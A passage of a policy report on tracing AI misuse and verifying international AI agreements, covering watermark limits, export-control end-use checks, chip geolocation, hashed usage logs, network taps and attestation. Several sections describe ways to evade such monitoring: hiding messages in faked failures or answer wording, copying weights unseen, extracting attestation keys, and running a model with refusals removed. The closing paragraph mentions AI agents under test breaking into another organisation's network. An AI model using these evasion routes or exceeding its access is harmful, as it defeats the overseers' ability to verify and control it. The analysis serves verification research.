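|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 140 | 5.7 | About 1 in 130 million |
| 20 tokens, unedited | 14 | 1.8 | About 1 in 17 |
| 200 tokens, after heavy rewriting | 108 | 1.1 | About 1 in 7 |

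The long, unedited text gives overwhelming evidence, while the 20-token command gives very little. Commands are harder to mark than this suggests, because the software can't swap a red token for a green one if the command would then stop working. If rewriting leaves the pattern intact in only a fifth of the text, as in the third row, the green share falls to 54 per cent and investigators would need about 5,000 tokens to reach the score that 200 unedited tokens gave.

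Someone who runs an open-weight model can usually avoid watermarking its output. The watermark is a pattern that the provider's software adds as it chooses each token, and a user with the weights can run the model with different software. Developers can try to train the pattern into the weights, but further training may weaken it. The absence of a watermark therefore doesn't rule out a particular model as the source of a text.

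Even a perfect result would identify the model but not the person who used it, because the model's text carries the same pattern for every customer. It might not even show that the model helped with the attack, since an attacker could write the malware himself and paste in a harmless paragraph from a chatbot.

A provider could give each account its own key, but it would then have to test a suspicious text against every account. With a million accounts, the 200-token text in the table would have slightly under a 1 per cent chance of matching at least one innocent account at that score, while the 20-token command would match tens of thousands of innocent accounts. Even a correct match would identify only the account, not the operator behind it.

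### Biological weapons and military targeting

Tracing is harder for biological weapons, because a pathogen carries no record of where the instructions for growing it came from. Investigators would probably have to find the suspects first, through purchases or informants, and then search their computers for evidence that they used an AI model. A saved conversation would show which service they used and perhaps which account. A long answer copied into laboratory notes might still carry a watermark, if the provider used one.

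It is often obvious which state carried out a military strike, but the damage at the site doesn't show whether a model chose the target. The pace of an air campaign could provide a clue, much as the rate of requests did for GTG-1002. If a unit has 20 analysts who each work ten hours a day and need two hours to assess a target, they can assess 100 targets a day. If the unit approves 1,000 a day, its analysts are either spending far less time on each one or relying on software, which might be an ordinary database with no AI model in it. To establish whether a model was used, investigators would need a contract, a leak or the military's own logs.

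## Inspecting after delivery: what export-control checks show

In an end-use check, export-control officials visit a buyer to see whether it kept its promises. They can do this because they have a record of what left the country, who bought it and what the buyer promised, whereas investigators who start from an attack may never find the account behind it. A government that wants to restrict how foreign customers use AI could use similar checks, and audits of the US programmes give a good idea of how well end-use checks work.

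### One check, from licence to consequence

Suppose a US company sells a precision machine tool to a factory in Malaysia. The tool is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, so the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls its export. The licence names the factory as the buyer and forbids it to resell the tool or make weapons parts with it.

The steps that follow appear in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which examined controls on exports to Russia and Belarus. A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky deals and picks this one. She tries to get the invoice, the shipping papers and the licence conditions from the exporter. An export control officer, usually based at a US embassy, then visits the factory, looks for the tool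 and checks that the factory is using it as promised. He recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor makes the final decision:

- Favourable: the buyer is complying with the licence and US export rules.
- Unfavourable: there are signs of a breach, such as a missing tool or an unauthorised use.
- Unverified: the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or he couldn't find the business.

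After an unfavourable rating, the specialist opens an investigative lead and puts the buyer on an internal watch list, so its future licence applications get closer scrutiny. An unverified buyer also goes on the watch list, and the specialist may nominate it for the public Unverified List.

Unfavourable and unverified ratings should be counted separately, because an officer who can't find a company has good reason to suspect it but hasn't shown that it misused anything. Officers conducted 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, and the bureau rated 38 of them unfavourable (5.6 per cent) and 94 unverified (13.9 per cent). The bureau told the auditors that nearly 20 per cent had "unfavorable outcomes", a figure it can reach only by adding the two together.

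### The three US programmes

The Commerce Department's checks cover dual-use goods. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers weapons that companies sell abroad under licence, and the Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers weapons that the US government transfers to other governments.

| Programme | Latest figures | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department checks | 1,840 checks in 73 countries, fiscal year 2025 | 5.6% unfavourable and 13.9% unverified among checks related to Russia and Belarus, 2022–23 |
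| Blue Lantern | More than 390 checks begun in 82 countries, fiscal year 2025 | 27% of the 350 or so closed cases unfavourable |
| Golden Sentry | At least one routine check a quarter by each responsible US office abroad, plus yearly counts of the most sensitive weapons | 158 possible violations on file in February 2025 |

The Commerce Department's total comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before shipment, to confirm that the buyer was genuine. The bureau also processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 17 for every check, though this comparison is loose because some checks concern goods that needed no licence.

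Few people do this work. There were 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, according to the findings of a House bill reproduced on congress.wiki. Officers carried out about 88 per cent of that year's checks. If there were 11 of them all year, each made about 147 visits on average, or three a week, often in several countries.

In fiscal year 2024, the bureau selected only 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a visit, or about one in 10,000, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The bureau objects to such comparisons because most exports are harmless or outside its jurisdiction, which is fair. But even if good targeting made each illegal shipment 100 times likelier than average to get a visit, a smuggler who sent ten would face only about a 9 per cent chance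 that an officer would check any of them.

The auditors asked the bureau to work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. It declined, arguing that a fixed number would push staff to rush their visits.

Blue Lantern's high failure rate partly reflects which deals officials choose to check. They use a watch list of about 295,000 names to flag applications for possible checks, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the programme's annual report. The 27 per cent rate therefore doesn't measure how many of all buyers of American arms break the rules. The rate also varies a good deal from year to year, and in 2024 it was more than one-third.

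Golden Sentry is the closest precedent for a restriction on use, because governments that receive US weapons agree to limits on how they use them as well as on how they transfer and store them. Where an agreement sets no specific terms, the law limits use to purposes such as legitimate self-defence and internal security. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the inspections work. Staff at US diplomatic posts make routine checks during other duties, such as looking over helicopters when they visit a base. They inventory the most sensitive weapons by serial number once a year and inspect the storage site. One official always checked the seals on missile containers and, if a seal was broken, examined the missile for tampering.

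These inspections can reveal a lost missile or an unlocked store, but GAO found in 2022 that the Pentagon's monitoring was not designed to detect whether weapons were used for a forbidden purpose. As of September 2024, the Pentagon and the State Department were still working on a study to evaluate the programme. Officials learned of some possible violations from other sources, including 12 of the 158 from the news or social media and 15 from the foreign governments themselves.

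### When a government blocks a check

American officers have no power to enter a factory abroad, so they need the buyer's cooperation and often the host government's. Refusal to cooperate was the leading cause of unfavourable Blue Lantern results in 2025 and was a factor in 55 of the roughly 95 unfavourable cases.

In mainland China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges inspection visits and can delay them indefinitely. In February 2022 the US Commerce Department put 33 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List because it could not check them. Their suppliers could no longer use certain licence exemptions, and had to get a signed statement from the buyer before shipping goods that needed no licence.

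On 7 October 2022, the department added deadlines. If a host government prevented a check for 60 days after the request, the department would begin adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a successful check, it would begin moving the company to the Entity List. Companies on the Entity List need a licence to receive controlled US goods, and the government usually refuses it. That December, the department removed about 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List after completing their checks. It moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List because Russia was still blocking visits.

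The number of checks in China rose sharply after the policy began.

| Fiscal year | Checks selected in China and Hong Kong |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 |
| 2021 | 84 |
| 2022 | 62 |
| 2023 | 238 |
| 2024 | 174 |

The policy probably helped. The timing fits, because the 2023 fiscal year began six days before the announcement. But China also lifted its pandemic restrictions that winter, which would have made visits easier anyway, and the figures don't separate the mainland from Hong Kong, so we can't tell from them how much the policy helped.

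The penalty falls on the company even when its government is to blame. This can work if the government wants its companies to keep buying American goods, as China's did. Russia had little reason to cooperate, since the United States was already denying it most high-risk technology. A similar rule for AI would therefore work only while the customer still needed something from the supplier, such as new chips or continued access to a model on the supplier's servers. It would have little effect on a customer that already had the weights.

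A four-month delay is also more damaging to inspections of software than of machinery, because the operator of a data centre could delete a model and its logs in an afternoon, while a factory would have trouble replacing a machine tool it had sold. An AI agreement would need much shorter deadlines, or a duty to preserve records from the day the inspector asks to visit.

### Inspections that never happened

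Exports selected for a check don't always get one. The bureau selected 642 exports to China and Hong Kong for checks between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, and the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found 99 of those cases still open. In 23 of them, nobody had carried out the check. The other 76 had missed the bureau's deadlines for closing a case, half of them by more than a year. The bureau's managers learned of the problem from the auditors, because their computer system can't alert anyone to an overdue check and supervisors have to open each case to see its status.

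Because of the delays, specialists did not put Chinese parties on the watch list after 13 unsatisfactory checks and did not open an investigative lead after five. In the Russia and Belarus cases, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found that one party went on the watch list 706 days after its case closed and that 15 others were never added. One company had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to have received the goods, and ignored the request for a check. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

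The records were also poor. Auditors reviewed 157 of the Russia and Belarus checks and found that 111 were missing supporting documents in the case system. Staff later produced more documents for 79 of these, but for seven checks they couldn't find even the officer's report of the visit. A favourable rating without any documents is weak evidence to present to a foreign government or a court.

War makes inspections harder still. The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in October 2022 that the department could not monitor weapons in Ukraine as its own policy required, because it had so few people there (Federal Times, 2024). By June 2023, inventories were overdue for 59 per cent of the specially monitored equipment, or more than $1 billion of nearly $1.7 billion (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon’s aid to Ukraine poorly tracked and monitored despite improvements*). The inspector general warned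 that delays could increase the risk of theft, though an overdue inventory doesn't mean that the weapons were missing. The embassy in Kyiv also made few in-person checks of the $311.7 million of property that the State Department was responsible for monitoring (Washington Tariff & Trade Letter).

In 2022 the Pentagon began letting governments in war zones do their own counts of the weapons and report the results, to supplement what US officials could see. This is a sensible compromise for missiles because an inspector can check the serial numbers later. It would be much riskier for AI use because a later inspector may find no trace of what happened.

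Even a reported violation may not be investigated or resolved. GAO found that 23 of the 53 open investigations on the Pentagon's list had reached the State Department more than three years earlier. In one closed case, an adversary had obtained an anti-tank missile. The Pentagon had the missile's serial number on file, but the responsible State Department official said he had not investigated. Since 2019 the State Department has reported three violations to Congress. It could not show that it had assessed whether more than 150 other incidents met the legal test for reporting.

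A 2025 law requires the Bureau of Industry and Security to report to Congress every year on end-use checks and on licence applications involving restricted companies, according to Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). An AI agreement could go further and require each inspecting government to publish how many of its checks are overdue. Publishing that number for export-control checks would have exposed the neglected China cases years earlier.

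### Finding and counting AI chips

AI chips suit this kind of inspection fairly well because they are expensive, have serial numbers and sit in buildings that use a lot of electricity. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of its servers to China through front companies in South-East Asia. The charges are unproven. At an illustrative $300,000 per server, that would be more than 8,000 machines, and an officer who visited the declared buyer should notice if they were missing.

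An inspector would need to do more than count boxes, because a smuggler could leave empty cases or older machines in place of the servers. A better test is to switch on a random selection of servers, authenticate each chip using a secret key stored inside it, and compare the results with the manufacturer's records.

Regular inventories would also help. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares them to the lists that nuclear facilities give the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks those lists against its own inspections. She thinks the idea is sound but hard to put into practice soon, because no international body has the power to demand such inventories.

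Some of the US conditions on selling Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China are easier to check than others. The Trump administration decided in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the chip. Under the licensing rule that followed in January 2026, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips before shipment, and sales to China could not exceed half the volume sold to US customers. Officials can check both conditions without leaving the United States. The rule also barred military use and required buyers to have adequate security procedures. Officials would need access to a Chinese data centre, and to records that its operator controls, to check those conditions.

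### Measuring distance with a signal

A chip can also help to prove its own location. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

*d* = 300 × *t* / 2 kilometres

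A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. The true distance is usually shorter, because light in a fibre-optic cable travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and the chip takes time to compute its answer.

Suppose a buyer says its chips are in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets a reply from one of them in 2 milliseconds. That chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can only make a chip seem further away than it is, by delaying its reply.

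A quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may mean either that it has moved or that the network is busy. The test also can't always show which side of a border a chip is on. A reply within 2 milliseconds to a server in Hanoi, for example, is consistent with a chip in southern China, though using several servers narrows the area. The result also depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could use a cheap computer near the server to answer in the chip's place. A chip that never replies may be broken, stolen or on a network with no outside connection.

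In December 2025, Nvidia described optional software that could help data-centre operators establish where its chips were running. A smuggler would not install an optional tool. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have made location verification compulsory for advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law. Exporters would also have had to report credible signs that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. The bill's main requirement concerned a chip's location, so even a perfect verification system would not show what the chip was being used for.

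### What a visit to a data centre would miss

An inspector who finds a missile in its sealed container can tell that it has not been fired, but finding a chip in its declared rack doesn't show what the chip was used for. The chip would look the same whether it had been used the previous night to forecast the weather or to choose targets.

| Question | Missile | AI chip | Copied model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
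| How many are there? | Count the serial numbers | Count the serial numbers and test the keys | Nobody can know |
| Where are they? | Visit the store | Visit the site or time a signal | Possibly on any suitable computer |
| Has anyone used them? | Look for broken seals and missing missiles | Examine power and workload records, if the operator kept them | Examine the user's own logs, if there are any |
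| For what purpose? | Investigate the strike | Examine the customer's records and the text of requests | Examine the same records, if anyone can find the user |

An officer could still find useful evidence of military use. If a company declared a commercial data centre and he found soldiers running it, he would have strong grounds for an unfavourable rating under a ban on military customers. He couldn't tell from the visit whether they were using the chips to choose targets or for routine administration. He would probably learn nothing about biological weapons or autonomous cyber operations, because a company can work on either without its offices or machines looking unusual. He would have to examine what the chips were computing, which requires monitoring inside the data centre.

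Remote access weakens the method further. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 1,000 chips, keeps them all in its declared building and rents them to a military laboratory in another country. The count is correct, the chips pass the location test and the officer sees nothing wrong. To find out who was renting the chips, he would need the company's customer list, contracts and connection records, and would then have to establish who owned each customer, which is the same work a cloud company does when it verifies its customers.

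US export law was written for goods that are shipped, and it has been slow to address remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control foreigners' remote use of restricted technology. The department's remote-access rule requires a licence for some of the largest arrangements, but its threshold is far too high to cover a customer who rents a few dozen chips to run a large open model.

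End-use checks are least suited to model weights. A check often detects diversion by finding that something is missing, but copying a file leaves the original in place. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights in 19 minutes. An inspector who arrived the next day would find the declared copy on the declared server, and could give a favourable rating while another copy ran somewhere else.

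## Making one country's usage records credible to another

An inspector who wants to know what a foreign data centre's chips were used for needs the operator's usage records. The law of the country where the records are kept may forbid the operator to share them. Even if the operator does share them, a rival government has good reason to doubt records that come from the country it is checking.

### Conflicting orders over one log

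A usage log is often subject to the laws of both the country where it is stored and the company's home country. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" when they receive a valid order, even if they store it abroad. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, although other GDPR provisions may still allow the transfer. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law prohibits organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without the Chinese authorities' approval.

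Suppose a German engineering firm uses a model through a US cloud company, which keeps the usage log in Frankfurt. An American hospital traces a cyberattack to the firm's account, and a US court orders the cloud company to produce the prompts. If the company refuses, the court can hold it in contempt. If it complies without a proper basis in the GDPR, European regulators can fine it up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The company can ask the court to take this conflict into account, or the US authorities can request the log through a treaty. A treaty request could take months, and many providers would have deleted the prompts by then. If the company had stored the log in Shanghai, it would need the Chinese government's permission to hand it over.

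In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee French citizens' data would never go to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. He added that this had never happened. A government worried about such transfers can keep its sensitive logs on its own machines, but then most foreign examiners cannot access them.

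Court orders are of little use between rival governments, because no US judge can make the Chinese army produce a log. An agreement to share usage records would need each government's consent in advance, including any approval its own law requires. The side receiving the records would then worry that someone had altered them, that some use had never been logged, or that the model that ran was not the one declared.

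### Committing to records before a dispute

Governments can use hashes to expose edits to each other's logs, just as customers can with their own. Each evening, a government could give its rival a hash of that day's log. The hash is called a commitment because it fixes the log's contents without revealing them.

With one hash for the whole log, the government would have to reveal a full day's use to prove the contents of a single record. A hash tree avoids this. Software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash is left. With 100 million records this takes 27 rounds. The government can then prove that any one record was in the log by revealing that record and 27 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte. It should also add a secret random number to each record before hashing it, because the rival could otherwise guess short prompts,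 hash the guesses and look for a match.

The rival can check a random sample of the records. Suppose that 1 per cent of them are false and it checks 300. The chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so it has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. Checking 300 records works about as well for a log of a billion as for a log of a million. In an example from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator that misreports 0.1 per cent of its records.

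Sampling is much less useful against a government that falsifies only a few records. If it changed only the ten records, out of 100 million, that concerned a weapons project, the rival would have to check about 26 million to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. The rival would also need some way to recognise a false record, because the hash proves only that the record hasn't changed since the commitment, and the government could have falsified it before then. Sampling also can't reveal use that was never logged.

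### Measuring traffic independently

To detect unlogged use, the rival needs a measurement that the operator can't control. Cankaya and colleagues propose taking it from the cables that connect an AI data centre to the outside world. Each cable would pass through a device that hashes the data going in and out and sends only the hashes to the rival. The rival could later choose any hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a separate facility, which would check the data without showing it to the rival. If the operator could not produce the matching data, or could not explain it as part of its declared work, the rival would have evidence of undeclared use.

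The design does not require either side to trust the other's electronics. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the rival, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave. The device also overwrites the parts of each network packet where the operator could hide a message. It fills some of them with random numbers. Neither side should be able to choose these alone, so each side commits to a number before either reveals its own. The device then combines the two by writing a 1 wherever their binary digits differ, so 0110 and 1010 give 1100. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

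Some ways of smuggling information out would remain. An operator could fake hardware failures and encode a message in where each answer breaks off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 1,000 bits a day this way without showing an unusual number of failures. The operator could hide far more in the wording of the answers, up to 40 megabits a second in the worst case, which is enough to copy a one-terabyte model in under three days.

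Even faked failures, the slower method, could carry enough information to break a ban on targeting. It takes about 42 bits to specify a location on Earth to within roughly ten metres, so a list of 100 targets needs about 4,200 bits. Faked failures could carry that list in four or five days, and hidden variations in wording could carry it almost instantly. The design doesn't limit hidden messages going in, so aerial photographs could arrive disguised in ordinary requests. Cankaya and colleagues think trying to block every hidden bit is probably futile, and would rely on further checks inside the data centre to detect the hidden computation.

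Nobody has tested the full design on real equipment. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. They point out that other companies and researchers have built individual parts that run fast enough, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

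The design also assumes that data leaves the building only through the cables. Somebody would have to guard against hidden radio transmitters, for example, and an officer working inside could read a target list off a screen. The operator would have to keep everything the device had hashed for as long as the agreement required, which could be far longer than the month or two that many providers keep text.

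### Re-running requests to identify the model

A complete, unaltered log could still list the wrong model as the source of the answers. A ministry might declare a model that refuses to help with weapons but run a copy with the refusals removed. To check, an examiner can re-run a sample of the logged requests on the declared model and compare the answers with those in the log.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and uses a random number to choose one. Software generates these random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the operator has recorded the seed, the examiner can give the declared model the same prompt and seed and should get the same answer. A different model will usually start choosing different words. The more similar the two models are, the more text the examiner needs to tell them apart.

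Even an honest operator's answers may not match exactly, because chips round their results. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant figures. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. The order of addition can change with the number of requests the chip is processing at once, and a tiny difference in the result sometimes changes which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. Examiners therefore have to tolerate some mismatches, which a dishonest operator could use to hide messages in the wording.

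According to Cankaya and colleagues, the checks from Rinberg and colleagues' work on the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B limit hidden information to about 0.1 bits per token, less than 0.5 per cent of the theoretical maximum. The estimate of 40 megabits a second assumes this limit, with 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second. Exact matches would reduce the rate further. Inference can already give identical results when the hardware, software and number of requests processed together stay the same. In April 2026 DeepSeek published software for its V4 model whose results don't depend on how many requests are processed together.

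Re-running sampled requests requires the model's weights, a detailed record of the settings, and either the same type of chip or software that imitates it precisely. Few companies would give their weights to a rival government, so the re-running would have to happen in a facility that stopped either side from taking data out. A perfect match between the new outputs and the logged ones would confirm which model handled the sampled requests, but not which model handled any that weren't logged.

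### Attestation and physical attacks

Attestation could save much of this work. When a processor with this feature starts up, it hashes the software it is loading and signs the hash with a secret key stored inside the chip. The rival checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the agreed software. If both checks pass, and the software identifies the model it loads, the rival knows what ran without seeing any prompts.

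The method fails if someone extracts the key. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack that extracts keys using equipment costing less than $1,000. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. The encryption always encoded the same value at the same address in the same way, which helped them recover secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. They could then forge attestations, including some meant to show that Nvidia's protections for AI chips were switched on.

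Intel and AMD do not design these features to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a cloud company and trusts it to secure the building. But in an agreement between rivals, the operator under suspicion owns the building and can open the servers at any time. Tamper-proof cases, cameras and surprise visits would make an attack harder, but inspectors would have to keep up these measures at every site.

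The two governments would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. China might suspect that a US company had kept copies of the keys or built in a hidden flaw, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. Cankaya and colleagues designed their device to avoid this problem, citing a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues that found no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

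### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six methods because every method has gaps. The plan draws on published research and 18 expert interviews.

| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A trace of what each chip did, for confidential analysis | Untrusted suppliers and unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
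| Network taps | Data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power use, to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate, trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know about a breach | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
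| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Some people can lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check it |

Baker and colleagues think that each layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own. But they expect that a determined state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until much more research is done. The staff-based layers need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. Leaks from staff were vital in exposing the Israeli military's use of Azure, but some of those staff worked for an American company and had access to a free press. Staff at an army's own data centres would face much greater risks if they leaked.

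The value of six layers depends on how independent they are. If each had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation and they were all independent, a violation would escape all six 1.6 per cent of the time. If the three human sources always succeeded or failed together, perhaps because only a few loyal officers knew of the violation, that figure would rise to about 6 per cent. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which seems optimistic for whistleblowing and interviews, since both depend on the same employees.

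The proposal also covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months. That includes training a leading model or offering it to millions of people, but not a small group running an open model to plan a biological attack. The proposal could still help find such a group if the group used a large declared service, because a credible log of that service would include their requests.

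### Purpose and military secrecy

If a rival had a complete, unaltered log and knew which model had produced each answer, the two governments could check compliance with a ban on help with biological weapons by running an agreed classifier over the log inside a protected facility and releasing only the results. They would first have to agree on how to treat vaccine laboratories and who could examine flagged conversations. For cyber operations, the rival would also need proof of authorisation, and a military command is unlikely to show an adversary its orders.

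Perfect logs would be least useful for a ban on using AI for targeting, because they would usually omit the officer's decision to strike. Cankaya and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the declared work is allowed, and Baker and colleagues warn that a technical rule may be verifiable without serving the policy it was written for.

A government could commit to its strike approvals in the same way as its usage logs. Each evening it would send the rival a single hash covering all of that day's approvals, and after a disputed strike it could reveal the relevant approval. This would show that the approval existed by that evening, but not that the officer gave it before the strike or considered it for more than a second. Still, the method needs few resources and would not require either side to admit foreign inspectors.

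Any state seems very unlikely to open its military inference to a rival today. Images sent to the models would show what its satellites and drones can see, and the questions would reveal what its commanders do not know. Even a stream of hashes could be dangerous, because a sudden tenfold rise in activity might warn the rival of an attack. The military could hide the rise by constantly sending dummy requests, though this would use extra computing power.

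States have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases to check the number of warheads on missiles. But counting warheads does not reveal where a country plans to aim them, whereas a log of AI use in targeting might. Rivals are more likely to agree to checks on civilian data centres only. Such an agreement might help detect AI use in biological weapons work, but it would not cover most military targeting, and either side could move other forbidden work to its exempt military sites.

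### The US-China dialogue

Talks between the United States and China are at a far earlier stage. The two countries held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported that officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving each other early warning of threats.

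During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and create a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). The White House announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would qualify or what information each side would share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

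On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced an understanding on military AI, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

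VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks includes that understanding. China's foreign ministry said that the two countries should keep AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, in Czech). On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work in practice.

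Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. If one approval is enough, the understanding will be very easy to keep, because a person nearly always orders a major operation, and a model could then choose every target. If each strike needs its own approval, the approval records become essential evidence, and neither government has offered to share them.

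The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The commitments announced before then cover incident warnings and an expected exchange of testing methods. They do not include sharing usage logs or hashes of logs, or giving access to data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

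Even the incident channel depends on domestic reporting rules. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their big AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). California and New York have such reporting laws, but these require companies to report to state authorities and don't provide for passing reports to China.

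The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. Suppose the agents OpenAI was testing in July had broken into a Chinese hospital's network instead of Hugging Face's. If OpenAI had already been giving both governments a daily hash of its test records, it could have produced the agents' instructions and shown that nobody had rewritten them after the break-in. China might still suspect that the instructions were false from the start, or that OpenAI had left other instructions out of the records.
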